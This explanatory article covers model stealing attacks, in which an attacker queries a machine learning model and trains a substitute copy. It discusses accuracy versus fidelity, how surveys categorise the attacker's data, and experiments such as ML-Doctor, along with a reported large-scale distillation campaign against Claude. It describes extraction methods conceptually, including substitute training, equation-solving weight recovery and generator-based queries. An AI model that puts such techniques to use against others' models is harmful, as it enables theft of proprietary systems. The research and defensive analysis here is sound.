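# What model stealing attackers are assumed to know about the training data

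## How a model is copied through its query interface

A model stealing attack, also known as model extraction, copies a machine learning model that the attacker can use but cannot inspect. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records the answers and trains a second model on them. Such attacks are possible because many companies sell predictions over the internet, often for a fee per request, while keeping the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and training data to themselves. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out early that a prediction service earns money only if strangers can query it, but those queries let a stranger rebuild the model.

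Ten years on, attackers also use this method on the largest language models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models, in order to improve their own models. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers also use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on early evidence, that new methods had cut the data harvested this way by around 90 to 99%. All of these figures come from Anthropic itself.

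Much of the research is on a smaller scale and concerns models that classify images. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 97 papers on methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers. The procedure is also easiest to follow for these models.

### From query to copy

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or lorry. The classifier the attacker wants to copy is called the target model. The attacker starts with a collection of inputs, such as a folder of photographs, called the attacker's data. These inputs don't need labels, because the target model will label them. This saves the attacker one of the costly parts of building a model, since people often have to label data by hand.

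The attacker sends the photographs to the target model and stores each answer with its photograph. Each such exchange is a query, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker can make. Price, a daily limit or a monitoring system that cuts off suspicious customers can set this budget. The attacker then chooses a design for the substitute model and trains it on the stored pairs, using the target's answers in place of human labels. The substitute can differ internally from the target, but it must accept the same inputs and return the same kind of answer. In more elaborate versions, the attacker alternates between training and querying, and uses each new round of queries on the photographs where the partly trained substitute is least confident.

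The substitute model is also called a surrogate, knockoff, student or clone, and the attacker's data is also called a thief dataset or transfer set (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, 2023).

How much an attacker learns from one query depends on how much detail the model returns. The simplest response is a label, such as "dog". Many services return a probability for every class. From "dog 0.70, wolf 0.28, cat 0.02", the attacker can see that this dog lies near the border with wolves, which the label alone would not show. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of detail, from the label up to the raw scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities.

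Some services add an explanation to the prediction, such as a map of the regions of the picture that most influenced the result. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, treats these as separate from the prediction. A service can hide its parameters and still release gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the input changes), and an attacker can learn almost as much from the gradients as from the parameters. Richer answers can also make up for missing data. *Cutpurse* (2026) describes an earlier attack, MEGEX, that uses the returned gradients to train a generator, a model that produces artificial inputs, so the attacker needs no real inputs for the queries.

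### Accuracy and fidelity

An attacker who plans to sell predictions wants an accurate copy, while one who plans a further attack on the target model wants a copy that errs on the same inputs as the target. These aims call for different measures. Here f is the target model, f̂ is the substitute, and x₁ to x_N are N test inputs with true labels y₁ to y_N. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

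accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[ f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[ f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) ]

Accuracy measures how often the substitute's predictions are correct, while fidelity measures how often they match the target model's. The invented example below tests two substitutes, A and B, on ten photographs.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | cat | dog | cat | cat | dog | dog | cat | dog | cat | dog |
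| Target model | cat | dog | cat | cat | dog | dog | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| Substitute A | cat | dog | cat | cat | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| Substitute B | cat | dog | cat | cat | dog | dog | cat | dog | dog | cat |

The target model gets eight of the ten photographs right. Substitute A gets only photograph 8 wrong, so its accuracy is 9/10, higher than the target's. But it agrees with the target only on photographs 1 to 7, so its fidelity is 7/10. Substitute B gives the same answer as the target on all ten photographs, including the two errors, so its accuracy is 8/10 and its fidelity is 10/10. Which copy is better depends on what the attacker wants it for.

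The same thing happens with real models. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, attacked a classifier that was 93.61% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 45,000 queries, their substitute was 96.67% accurate and had a fidelity of 93.50%. It matched 98.44% of the target's correct predictions but only 21.13% of its mistakes. The substitute started from a model already trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, while the target learned from CIFAR-10 alone, which presumably explains some of the substitute's extra accuracy.

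An attacker can measure fidelity on any inputs because it requires no true labels. The score depends heavily on which inputs are used, so it means little unless they are known. In a 2019 experiment with small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues found 93.4% agreement on ordinary test pictures and 60.2% on random noise.

Many papers report a third measure, called transferability. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make the substitute model err, and transferability is the share of these examples that also make the target model err.

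### What "knowing the training data" can mean

A bakery wants a camera to pick out burnt loaves. On Monday the staff photograph 1,000 loaves, label each picture "burnt" or "good", and train a classifier on them. Those 1,000 pictures are the training set. The training distribution is the source of those pictures, meaning the bakery's recipe, ovens and camera, and the mix of pale, brown and black loaves they produce. If nothing changes overnight, pictures of Tuesday's loaves are new samples from the same distribution, although none of them is in the training set.

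Now a rival wants to copy the classifier. The rival may have obtained Monday's pictures, talked their way in on Tuesday and photographed new loaves with the same camera, or only read that one loaf in twenty burns and that the classifier has two classes. People could describe any of these rivals as "knowing the training data", but they know very different things. A rival with Monday's pictures can work out the share of burnt loaves, but nobody can recover the pictures from that share. Tuesday's pictures are as good a sample of the source as Monday's, but the classifier wasn't trained on them. That can matter because models often respond differently to inputs from their training set. Membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given record was in the training set, depend on this difference.

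All of these situations occur in the literature. In two 2019 experiments, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the target model's own training images without the labels. A researcher can simulate a supply of fresh samples by splitting a dataset, training the target model on one half and querying it with the other. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues limited the attacker's knowledge of the source to what a prediction service disclosed. One such service, BigML, displayed the range, mean and standard deviation of every input feature. An attacker learns little from these statistics, since the average age and average income of a bank's customers, for example, do not show which incomes go with which ages.

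Descriptions of what an attacker lacks tend to be less precise. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, assumes an attacker with no access to the target model's training data. Read literally, this means the attacker does not have the training records but could still have fresh samples or know facts about the data's source. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) also describes an attack that requires no direct access to the training set, but it lists synthetic samples from an estimated input distribution and compromised logs among the possible sources of queries. An attacker with a service's logs may have real customers' inputs, which could be very close to the training distribution.

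Researchers also don't agree on where knowledge of the training data belongs in a threat model, the description of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Jagielski and colleagues classify the training set as "deployment knowledge", along with the model's architecture. They classify public datasets for the same task as "domain knowledge", which they would usually grant to any attacker. Under this scheme, an attacker with no deployment knowledge could still have a million relevant photographs.

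### Four points at which data enters

An attack that sends few queries may still need many suitable images that it never sends to the target model. In one of the 2019 experiments, the attacker held all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and sent only 250 of them to the target. The attacker also trained on the rest, using a method called MixMatch to guess their labels. The substitute reached an accuracy of 87.98%. Ordinary training reached 53.35% with the 250 labelled images alone, and 86.51% with 4,000 queries.

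An attacker without suitable photographs can train a generator and query the target model with its output. Any real data used to train the generator shapes the queries, even though none of them is a real photograph. The same applies to a ready-made generator. Oliynyk and colleagues created their artificial dataset with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that others had trained on real images.

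A substitute model that starts from a pre-trained model already contains what that model learned from its own data, even before the first query. In one attack that the 2025 review discusses, the pre-training data included part of the target model's training set. Readers often cannot check for such overlap. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 29 of the 47 papers on image classifiers do not mention whether the substitute started from scratch or from pre-trained weights.

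The attacker may also hold out a validation set, a batch of inputs used to choose settings such as how long to train. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Attackers Can Do Better*, this set held 5,000 images. The attacker needs 5,000 more answers from the target model to measure fidelity on them, or 5,000 true labels to measure accuracy. An attack with a nominal budget of 1,000 queries may therefore use 6,000. The 2025 review, which shares three authors with that study, recommends that researchers count the validation set in the query budget when the target model has labelled it.

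A poorly chosen validation set also leads the attacker to overestimate the substitute's accuracy. In the same experiments, one substitute trained on generated images was 93.34% accurate on generated validation images but 78.88% accurate on real test photographs.

### Attacks that depend little on data

The term "model stealing" also covers side-channel attacks, in which the attacker measures the machine running the model, for example its power consumption, electromagnetic radiation or response time. An ordinary customer of a prediction service does not have the access this requires. Oliynyk and colleagues leave such attacks out of their comparison because the attackers' capabilities are too different.

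To recover a model's exact weights, the attacker treats the answer to each query as an equation and solves for the parameters. Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, computes a probability as 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the list of input features, w holds one weight per feature and β is a single constant. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, and the answers to d + 1 random inputs will, with high probability, determine them all. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries, and in 2019 Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of small neural networks with a related method. Such attacks work with meaningless inputs, so it hardly matters what the attacker knows about the training data.

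The attacker's data matters very much when the attacker trains a substitute model, because the substitute learns only from the examples it gets. Two papers could each report 90% fidelity after 10,000 queries, one using the target model's own training images and the other using holiday snapshots from the internet. The second attack would be far more worrying for the model's owner, since anyone can collect holiday snapshots. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that comparing two attacks is, in principle, meaningful only if both assume the same knowledge. Papers usually describe that knowledge with one of four category names, from "original data" to "data-free", but each name can cover several of the situations above, so researchers need to state more than the name before anyone can compare their attacks.

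## Forty-seven attacks sorted by the attacker's data

In their August 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers on stealing image classifiers by the kind of data the attacker had. The table gives their four categories. The examples assume a target model trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle.

| Category | Definition | Example of attacker's data | Papers |
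|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | Same distribution as the target's training data | CIFAR-10 photographs | 17 |
| Problem-domain data | Same context as the original data, different distribution | Photographs of the same ten classes from another collection, such as CINIC-10 | 4 |
| Non-problem-domain data | Fits neither the context nor the distribution of the original data | Photographs of house numbers | 18 |
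| Data-free | No real data used to obtain the substitute model | Images from a generator that never saw a photograph | 15 |

The last column adds up to more than 47 because six papers appear under more than one category.

Only a small fraction of the papers stated a threat model, and in some of those the experiments did not follow it, so the reviewers inferred most of the threat models from the experiments. An attack's category therefore reflects the conditions under which researchers tested it, which may be narrower than the conditions under which it works. For example, a method tested only on CIFAR-10 photographs counts as an attack with original data, even though it might have worked just as well with holiday snapshots. The reviewers point out that only an experiment could show whether it would.

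The attacker's data is harder to sort than other parts of the attacker's knowledge. Once researchers name the architectures of the target and the substitute, anyone can see whether they match, but two readers can know exactly which images the attacker used and still disagree about what to call them. The reviewers describe three such disagreements and offer their own solutions only as suggestions, since they see reasonable arguments for others.

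### An earlier version of the categories

The scheme goes back to the 2023 survey, in which Oliynyk and colleagues noted that research on model stealing had no clear definition of "domain". They borrowed one from transfer learning, the study of how to reuse what a model learned on one task for another. In that field a domain has two parts:

domain = ( 𝒳, P(X) )

The feature space 𝒳 is the set of all possible inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it contains every 32 by 32 pixel colour picture, including those that look like television static. The marginal distribution P(X) describes how likely each input is. Photographs of frogs and lorries are far more likely than static.

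On this account, problem-domain data has the same feature space as the original data and a similar, though not identical, distribution, such as pictures of faces when the target is a face recognition model. Non-problem-domain data is the same type of content, such as images for an image model, but has a quite different distribution. The definition sets no threshold for similarity, so it can't settle close cases. It also leaves out the task. A classifier that detects lorries in traffic camera pictures has the same P(X) as one that detects rain in those pictures. The review's definition uses the word "context" instead, which presumably includes the task, but a reader still has to decide whether photographs of wolves share a context with a class called "dog".

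For problem-domain data, the survey cites Papernot and colleagues (2017), who attacked a classifier of handwritten digits by querying it with digits they had made themselves. For non-problem-domain data, it cites *Copycat CNN* (2018), by Correia-Silva and colleagues, who used both kinds of data. *Attackers Can Do Better*, the March 2025 paper by Oliynyk and colleagues, includes their results against a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.3% accurate in its comparison of earlier attacks. The substitute was 90.0% accurate with 269,000 queries of problem-domain data, and 94.0% accurate with 3.4 million queries of non-problem-domain data. The non-problem-domain data produced the more accurate substitute but took more than twelve times as many queries, so these figures can't show which kind of data is more useful per query.

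The fourth category of the 2023 survey was "artificial data", which covered generated images, random noise and inputs computed without any natural examples. Its replacement, "data-free", describes what the attacker did without rather than the inputs themselves. Images from a generator trained on real photographs, for example, are artificial but not obviously data-free.

The ranking changed too. The survey ranked non-problem-domain data as the weakest knowledge, because anyone can collect it. It left artificial data unranked, because the value of that data depends on how the attacker makes it. By March 2025 the same researchers were describing the data-free attacker as the weakest, although the artificial images in their experiments came from Stable Diffusion and imitated problem-domain data. An attacker with such images may well be better off than one who has only non-problem-domain data,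 such as photographs of house numbers.

### Original or problem-domain data

The first disagreement is about experiments that split a dataset in half between the target model and the attacker. Some researchers use "original data" only for the training set, so the attacker's half counts as problem-domain data. Others count any sample from the training distribution as original.

In 2023, Oliynyk and colleagues defined original data as the data used to train the target model. In their 2025 review, they also count the attacker's half as original, even though it was not used for training. They accept that this attack differs from one that uses the training images themselves. They changed the definition because the attacker's half is still much closer to the training data than a separate collection would be.

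An advantage of the broad reading is that it reserves "problem-domain data" for material that really comes from somewhere else. But it gives the same label to the bakery's rival who has Monday's pictures and the one who photographed Tuesday's loaves, so a reader can't tell from the category whether an attack depends on having the training records.

The review's definition, which concerns samples from the same distribution, also differs slightly from its rule, which concerns unseen parts of the same dataset. For CIFAR-10 the two are nearly equivalent, since the unseen pictures are in a published collection. They differ more for a commercial model whose owner keeps the training data secret. An attacker might have excellent samples from the right source, but there would be no published dataset in which to look them up.

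### Problem-domain or non-problem-domain data

An attacker might download a million assorted photographs to query a CIFAR-10 classifier. The collection as a whole is unrelated to the task, but it will almost certainly include some pictures of cats, which the classifier was trained to recognise. Sometimes the same picture is in both the attacker's collection and the classifier's training data.

Some researchers remove the shared classes or pictures from the attacker's data, while others keep them and report the size of the overlap. Removing them brings the experiment closer to the stated threat model, but keeping them is arguably more realistic, because overlaps are often accidental and a real attacker could benefit from them too.

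Oliynyk and colleagues put both kinds of experiment under non-problem-domain data because more than half of the samples were unrelated in every paper concerned. This grouping can hide a large difference. Suppose that 40,000 of an attacker's 100,000 photographs show CIFAR-10 classes. That attacker has nearly as many relevant pictures as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. An attacker with 100,000 photographs of house numbers would get the same label despite having no relevant pictures.

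A percentage also depends on what one counts as overlap. Two datasets may share classes but no pictures, or they may contain the same picture, cropped or resized in one of them. The reviewers list the effect of such preprocessing as an open question. They also note that owners may train their models on public data, which an attacker can obtain without knowing it was used for training. They recommend that researchers check for unintended overlap with the training and test data.

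### Data-free or non-problem-domain data

The third disagreement is over whether attacks that query the target model with generated images are data-free. In the strict sense, an attack is data-free only if the attacker uses no real data at any stage. The loose sense requires only that the attacker train the substitute model without real data, so the attacker may have trained the generator on real photographs.

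The reviewers adopted the loose sense, though they give a good argument against it. An attacker who trains a generator on unrelated photographs needs the same data as one who sends those photographs straight to the target model, so by that argument the two attacks belong together. But many attacks that appear to need no photographs start from a public generator that somebody else trained on real ones. The reviewers ignored where the generator came from because they would otherwise have had to exclude these attacks too.

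Later in the review, Oliynyk and colleagues describe the disagreement slightly differently, with the stricter reading requiring only that the attacker send no real data to the target model. This gives three possible readings, which the table applies to three invented attacks. In each attack, the substitute model learns only from generated images.

| How the attacker gets the generator | No real data at any stage | No real data in the queries | No real data in training the substitute |
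|---|---|---|---|
| Trains it without any photographs | yes | yes | yes |
| Trains it on downloaded photographs, but never sends those to the target | no | yes | yes |
| Sends photographs to the target and trains it with the help of the answers | no | no | yes |

All three attacks are data-free under the reviewers' rule, including the last, in which the target model receives real photographs.

Black-Box Ripper, an attack by Barbalau and colleagues (2020), doesn't seem to follow that rule. According to the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, a generator produces images and an evolutionary algorithm selects those that the target model classifies with high confidence. If the substitute trains only on these images, the attack is data-free in the loose sense, but the survey's table lists it under non-problem-domain data. The table lists QUDA (2023) and an attack by Yang, Wu and Zhang (2023)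 as data-free, although the survey's discussion of pre-trained models mentions them together with Black-Box Ripper because all three use such a model to set up the generator.

The same doubt applies to GAME, an attack by Xie and colleagues (2022). As the survey describes it, the attacker trains a generator on problem-domain or non-problem-domain data, then uses the generator's images to train the substitute. The review lists GAME under both categories but not under data-free. Moving the two attacks to data-free would raise that category from 15 papers to 17 and leave three in the problem-domain category.

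### The same papers coded twice

An earlier table, which Oliynyk and colleagues published in March 2025, makes it clearer how much the sorting depends on who does it. Three of the review's four authors wrote that table, which covers 44 of the 47 papers. Seven papers have different codes in the two tables: the paper by Jagielski and colleagues, the attack on digit classifiers by Papernot and colleagues, CloudLeak (Yu and colleagues, 2020), DRMI (He and colleagues, 2021), D-DAE (Chen and colleagues, 2023), ShrewdAttack (Liu and colleagues, 2023) and a study by Yan and colleagues (2023) of the factors that affect these attacks.

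| Paper | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | original or non-problem-domain | original |
| DRMI | original or non-problem-domain | original |
| Papernot and colleagues | original or problem-domain | original |
| ShrewdAttack | original and problem-domain | original |
| CloudLeak | problem-domain | original and problem-domain |
| D-DAE | original, problem-domain or non-problem-domain | original and non-problem-domain |
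| Yan and colleagues | original, problem-domain or non-problem-domain | original and non-problem-domain |

The broader definition of original data may explain some of the changes. The March paper took its categories from the 2023 survey, where original data meant only the training set. Under the broader definition, unseen samples from the same dataset would move from problem-domain to original data, and the changes in the last five rows are all consistent with this. The definition can't explain why DRMI and the attack by Jagielski and colleagues lost their non-problem-domain label, since unrelated pictures are not original data under either definition.

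The August table lists the paper by Papernot and colleagues under original data alone, which is odd for another reason. In 2023 the paper was the reference for problem-domain data because the attackers had made their own digits. Those digits did not come from MNIST, the collection used to train the target model, so they should still count as problem-domain data under the new rule.

The recoding also makes attacks that use problem-domain data look rarer. In March, eight of the 44 papers (18%) were coded as using such data, compared with four of 47 (about 9%) in August. Both tables support the conclusion that these attacks are the least studied. Oliynyk and colleagues consider this a serious gap because, for images, having problem-domain data may be the most practical situation for a real attacker. But anyone who used the August table to find earlier problem-domain attacks would miss half of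 those in the March table.

### Other surveys and the missing definition

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, August 2025) instead describes the attacker's knowledge of the training distribution as a range, from knowing nothing about it to having similar datasets from the same domain. The range has no separate category for an attacker who holds the training set itself, the strongest position in the scheme of Oliynyk and colleagues.

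They also separate having data from knowing about its source. Their threat model includes the availability of data for training the substitute among the attacker's capabilities, along with queries, computing power and time. Here they distinguish only between data with a distribution similar to that of the target's training data and data with a different one. In the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, by contrast, data counts as knowledge and the query budget is the only capability.

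Separating knowledge from data has some merit. The bakery's rival who knew only the share of burnt loaves had knowledge without data, while one who finds a folder of unlabelled photographs may have good data without knowing how close it is to the bakery's. Zhao and colleagues, however, add a third place for data, in their classification of attacks. They list "data-driven attacks" alongside query-based attacks and say attackers turn to them when access to the target model becomes restricted. They put the training of substitute models under query-based attacks, even though the choice of data matters most for this method. An attack's label in one survey would therefore be hard to translate into the other's without going back to the experiment.

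Oliynyk and colleagues list "the current lack of a formal definition of attacker's knowledge about data" among the open questions in their review, and conclude that "more research and, ultimately, standards are required".

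## Training records or fresh samples from the same source

The broad definition of original data covers both the target model's training records and fresh samples from the same source. Experiments since 2021 suggest that the two produce different copies. Training records seem to produce a more accurate substitute model, while fresh samples produce one with higher fidelity, at least when the target model fits its training set much better than new data.

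### Why answers on the training set are different

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its predictions match the labels of the training records. A large network can often end up classifying every training record correctly, even the odd ones, and still get many new inputs wrong. This gap is called overfitting.

Suppose the bakery's classifier is right about all 1,000 of Monday's loaves but only 80% of new ones. A rival who sends in Monday's photographs gets back the same labels the staff wrote. These labels are all correct, so they reveal none of the classifier's mistakes. A rival who sends in 1,000 of Tuesday's photographs gets about 200 wrong labels. These errors make it harder to build an accurate substitute, but a rival who cares about fidelity needs them because they show where the classifier goes wrong.

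The probabilities differ too. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes:

H = − Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. For a loaf the classifier has memorised, a typical answer might be "burnt 0.99, good 0.01", which has an entropy of 0.08 bits. For a new loaf it might be "burnt 0.62, good 0.38", which has an entropy of 0.96 bits, close to the two-class maximum of 1. An attacker can tell from the 0.62 that the new loaf is near the border between the classes, but a loaf scored 0.99 could be brown or black.

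There are also reasons to expect the training records to help. If someone mislabelled a photograph of a pale loaf as burnt and the classifier memorised the mistake, only a rival with that photograph is likely to find it. A rival who also had the staff's labels and training settings could repeat the training without sending any queries. Only an experiment can show which of these effects is larger.

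### The ML-Doctor experiments

In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested the same attack with images from the target's own training set, which they call a "partial training dataset", and with new images from the same distribution, which they call a "shadow dataset". They rank an attacker with the partial training dataset as the stronger of the two. They did not test model stealing without any dataset, because they thought it unlikely to succeed.

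The researchers randomly divided each of four image datasets into four equal parts with no images in common, and trained the target model on one part. The attacker with a partial training dataset had 70% of that part, while the attacker with a shadow dataset had a different part. They measured fidelity, which they call agreement, on a third part that was not used to train either model. They used five network designs, which gave 20 target models, and ran every experiment ten times. Each attacker knew the target's design, received the probability of every class and trained a substitute of the same design on these probabilities.

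The table shows the results for SimpleCNN, a small four-layer network. The sizes of the collections determine the number of queries. All four targets classified 100% of their own training images correctly.

| Collection | Target's accuracy on unseen images | Queries: training records | Queries: shadow images | Fidelity: training records | Fidelity: shadow images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.3% | 12,250 | 17,500 | 90.6% | 93.2% |
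| UTKFace (faces) | 81.8% | about 3,850 | about 5,500 | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 70.7% | about 35,450 | about 50,650 | 75.4% | 80.3% |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 51.7% | 2,275 | 3,250 | 52.5% | 66.3% |

The attacker with the training records got the worse copy every time, by 2.6 to 13.8 percentage points. With VGG19, a much deeper network, the gap was 3.0 points on Fashion-MNIST, 10.1 on UTKFace and 11.1 on STL10. So access to the training records, which Liu and colleagues had ranked as the stronger position, was the weaker one for this attack. They suggest that the target answers more confidently on its own training images, and that an attacker learns less from such answers.

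The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attacker with the training records also had 30% fewer images. A further experiment makes it less likely that the smaller number of images explains the whole gap. Liu and colleagues trained new SimpleCNN targets with DP-SGD, which limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise during training, making individual records harder to memorise. Under the stricter of two settings on CelebA, the share of images that a membership inference attack classified correctly fell from 64.5% to 50.0%, no better than guessing, so the target was apparently treating its training images much like any others.

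If memorisation causes the gap in fidelity, the gap should shrink for targets trained with DP-SGD. It did, even though one attacker still had 30% fewer images. With one DP-SGD setting per dataset, the gap was zero on CelebA, 0.1 points on Fashion-MNIST, 0.7 on UTKFace and 2.4 on STL10. This is good evidence that memorisation causes the gap, but not proof, because the protected targets were also less accurate (34.7% on STL10 instead of about 52%), and a less accurate model may take fewer examples to copy.

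These figures also raise a doubt about another explanation in the same paper. Liu and colleagues found that heavily overfitted models are harder to steal, and explained this partly by the fact that an attacker usually can't get the exact training data. If that were the main obstacle, having 70% of the data should help most against the most overfitted target. But among the SimpleCNN targets, the training records did worst compared with the shadow images when the target was the most overfitted one. That model was trained on STL10, and its accuracy was 48.3 points lower on unseen images than on its training set.

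### The same comparison with equal amounts of data

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, removed the difference in numbers. They were studying distillation rather than theft, so the same people controlled both models. But they trained the student (the substitute, in attack terms) only on answers from the teacher (the target), without true labels, as an attacker would.

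The experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. The target trained on one half of the data, and the substitutes trained on the target's answers to that half, the other half or both. The target was either one ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, or several whose predictions were averaged.

Substitutes trained on the target's own half were more accurate than those trained on the fresh half, but their fidelity was lower. This would be expected if the target answered nearly all its training images correctly but made its typical mistakes on fresh ones. Using both halves gave the best results but also doubled the number of images, so it doesn't show that the training records add anything that more fresh samples would not.

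An attacker who wants to sell predictions would therefore do better with the training records, while one preparing a further attack on the target would do better with fresh samples. ML-Doctor's headline results for model stealing are for agreement, and on that measure alone the training records look worse.

Fresh samples can be enough to copy a simple target almost perfectly. Stanton and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, to 84 to 86% accuracy on only 200 handwritten digits. They then trained a second LeNet-5 on the target's answers to the 60,000 training digits of MNIST and up to about 700,000 images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. Nearly all of these images were new to the target, yet the copy agreed with it on more than 99% of test digits.

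The same approach worked less well with a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100. There was no public collection from the same distribution, so Stanton and colleagues added images from a generator trained on CIFAR-100. This increased the fidelity, but it stayed far below 99%, and the substitute became less accurate as its predictions moved closer to the target's. Before the extra images, the substitute had been more accurate than the target, which is only possible if it didn't reproduce some of the target's mistakes.

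Stanton and colleagues also warn that two models can agree often even if neither is a copy of the other. If two classifiers have accuracies a and b on the same test, they must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs, because both are right on at least that many. Two unrelated classifiers that are each 90.3% accurate, like the SimpleCNN target on Fashion-MNIST, agree on at least 80.6% of the pictures. For two that are 51.7% accurate, like the target on STL10, the minimum is 3.4%. Much of a 93.2% fidelity on Fashion-MNIST would therefore be there without any theft. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues also train a second substitute on the answers of an unrelated target and check how often it agrees with the original target, since only agreement above that level points to copying.

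### How much in-distribution data is worth

Whether the attacker has training records or fresh samples may matter less than whether they have either. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, describe an attacker by three things, which one can write as

attacker = ( D_in, D_out, π )

D_in is the attacker's data from the training distribution (in-distribution data). D_out is out-of-distribution data, which comes from anywhere else and so seems to include both problem-domain and non-problem-domain data. The query policy π is the attacker's rule for choosing which inputs to send to the target, for example at random or by picking those on which the substitute is least confident.

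Researchers can change one of these three parts while keeping the others fixed. This helps them find the cause of a good result, since one credited to the query policy may come from good data instead. In the 2024 journal version, Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to in-distribution data matters more than the other factors they studied, including the query policy. They argue that existing attacks implicitly rely on such access.

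The baseline attacker on CIFAR-10 had 10% of the target's training data, or 5,000 photographs. The attacker's substitute model was 79.21% accurate, compared with 95.54% for the target. The same test was repeated on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. With 10% of the training data, the substitute was 77.85% accurate, compared with 83.64% for the target.

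The loss was therefore 16.3 points for photographs but only 5.8 for sentences. Part of this difference may be due to the amount of data. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, so 10% of them is nearly eight times as many examples as 10% of CIFAR-10. Percentages are convenient for experiments, but a real attacker seldom knows how large the training set is.

An attacker can get more than 79.21% from 5,000 photographs. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues scored 7 points higher with 4,000 queries and ordinary training, so the training method matters too. In their MixMatch attack, D_in was the entire training set, although the attacker sent only 0.5% of it to the target.

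Out-of-distribution data helped less as the attacker's share of in-distribution data grew. A large set of unrelated photographs may help an attacker who has hardly any relevant ones, but it adds less for an attacker who already has thousands. An experiment that gives the attacker a large share of the training data may therefore show almost no benefit from outside data, even though such data could help an attacker with no training data a great deal.

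### A classifier with two features

A linear classifier with two features and invented numbers shows why queries from another source can reveal so little. The bakery's classifier scores each loaf for darkness, x₁, and dryness, x₂, and labels it burnt if x₁ + x₂ is more than 10. Nearly all real loaves score between 4 and 6 on both.

A rival who has never seen the bakery's bread sends two queries far from any real loaf. The classifier labels (1, 1) good and (20, 20) burnt. Suppose the rival has guessed that the rule has the form x₁ + x₂ > c and only needs to find c. Any value from 2 up to just below 40 fits both labels. If the rival picks 30, the substitute will match the target on both queries but label every real loaf good.

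Another rival sends the scores of two real loaves. The classifier labels (4.5, 5) good and (5, 5.5) burnt, so c must lie between 9.5 and 10.5. This range is 1 wide, while the other rival's two queries left a range 38 wide.

Probabilities help the attacker only if they are precise enough. Suppose the classifier computes the probability of "burnt" as 1/(1 + e^−(x₁ + x₂ − 10)) and the service rounds it to two decimals. For the two distant queries, the service returns 0.00 and 1.00, which are no more informative than the labels. For the two loaves, it returns 0.38 and 0.62, which show how close each loaf is to the border.

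If a linear classifier's answers weren't rounded, real samples would give the attacker no advantage. The classifier applies the same formula to every input, so a few exact answers on almost any inputs would reveal it. A deep network's formula changes from one region of inputs to another, so even exact answers on images of house numbers may reveal little about how it classifies images of frogs.

### Is the target only a source of labels?

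Shafran and colleagues compared substitutes trained on the target's answers with substitutes trained on the true labels, and found that the target's answers gave little advantage. This suggests that a substitute's performance comes mostly from the attacker's own data, and that the target only supplies labels. The attacker would then save the cost of having people label the data but not the cost of collecting it, although papers on model stealing commonly claim or assume that the attacker saves both.

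The way the study measures knowledge weakens this comparison. Shafran and colleagues describe an attacker who can sample from the target's distribution, but in the experiments that attacker has part of the target's training set. If the target has learned its training records almost perfectly, its labels for them nearly match the true labels. One would then expect two substitutes, one trained on each set of labels, to be about equally accurate, whatever the target might have contributed on other inputs.

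With fresh samples, the two sets of labels would differ. A target that is 95.54% accurate would mislabel about 220 of 5,000 new photographs, which might not matter much. On MNLI, a target that is 83.64% accurate would mislabel about 6,400 of the 39,300 pairs in a 10% share. Shafran and colleagues suggest that in-distribution data with no overlap with the training set would work just as well for the attacker, but they don't test this. Judging by the results of Stanton and colleagues, an attacker with only fresh samples would probably get a substitute with slightly lower accuracy and slightly higher fidelity than the one in these experiments.

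Another experiment tests how much the attacker depends on answers to out-of-distribution queries. The target checks whether each query looks like in-distribution data and gives an uninformative answer if it doesn't. The attacker can then learn only from queries that pass the check, and having data from the right source helps with those. With a high threshold, the check also spoils answers to genuine in-distribution queries, so honest customers would get useless predictions. For example, a bakery that changed its lighting might no longer get proper answers from its own classifier.

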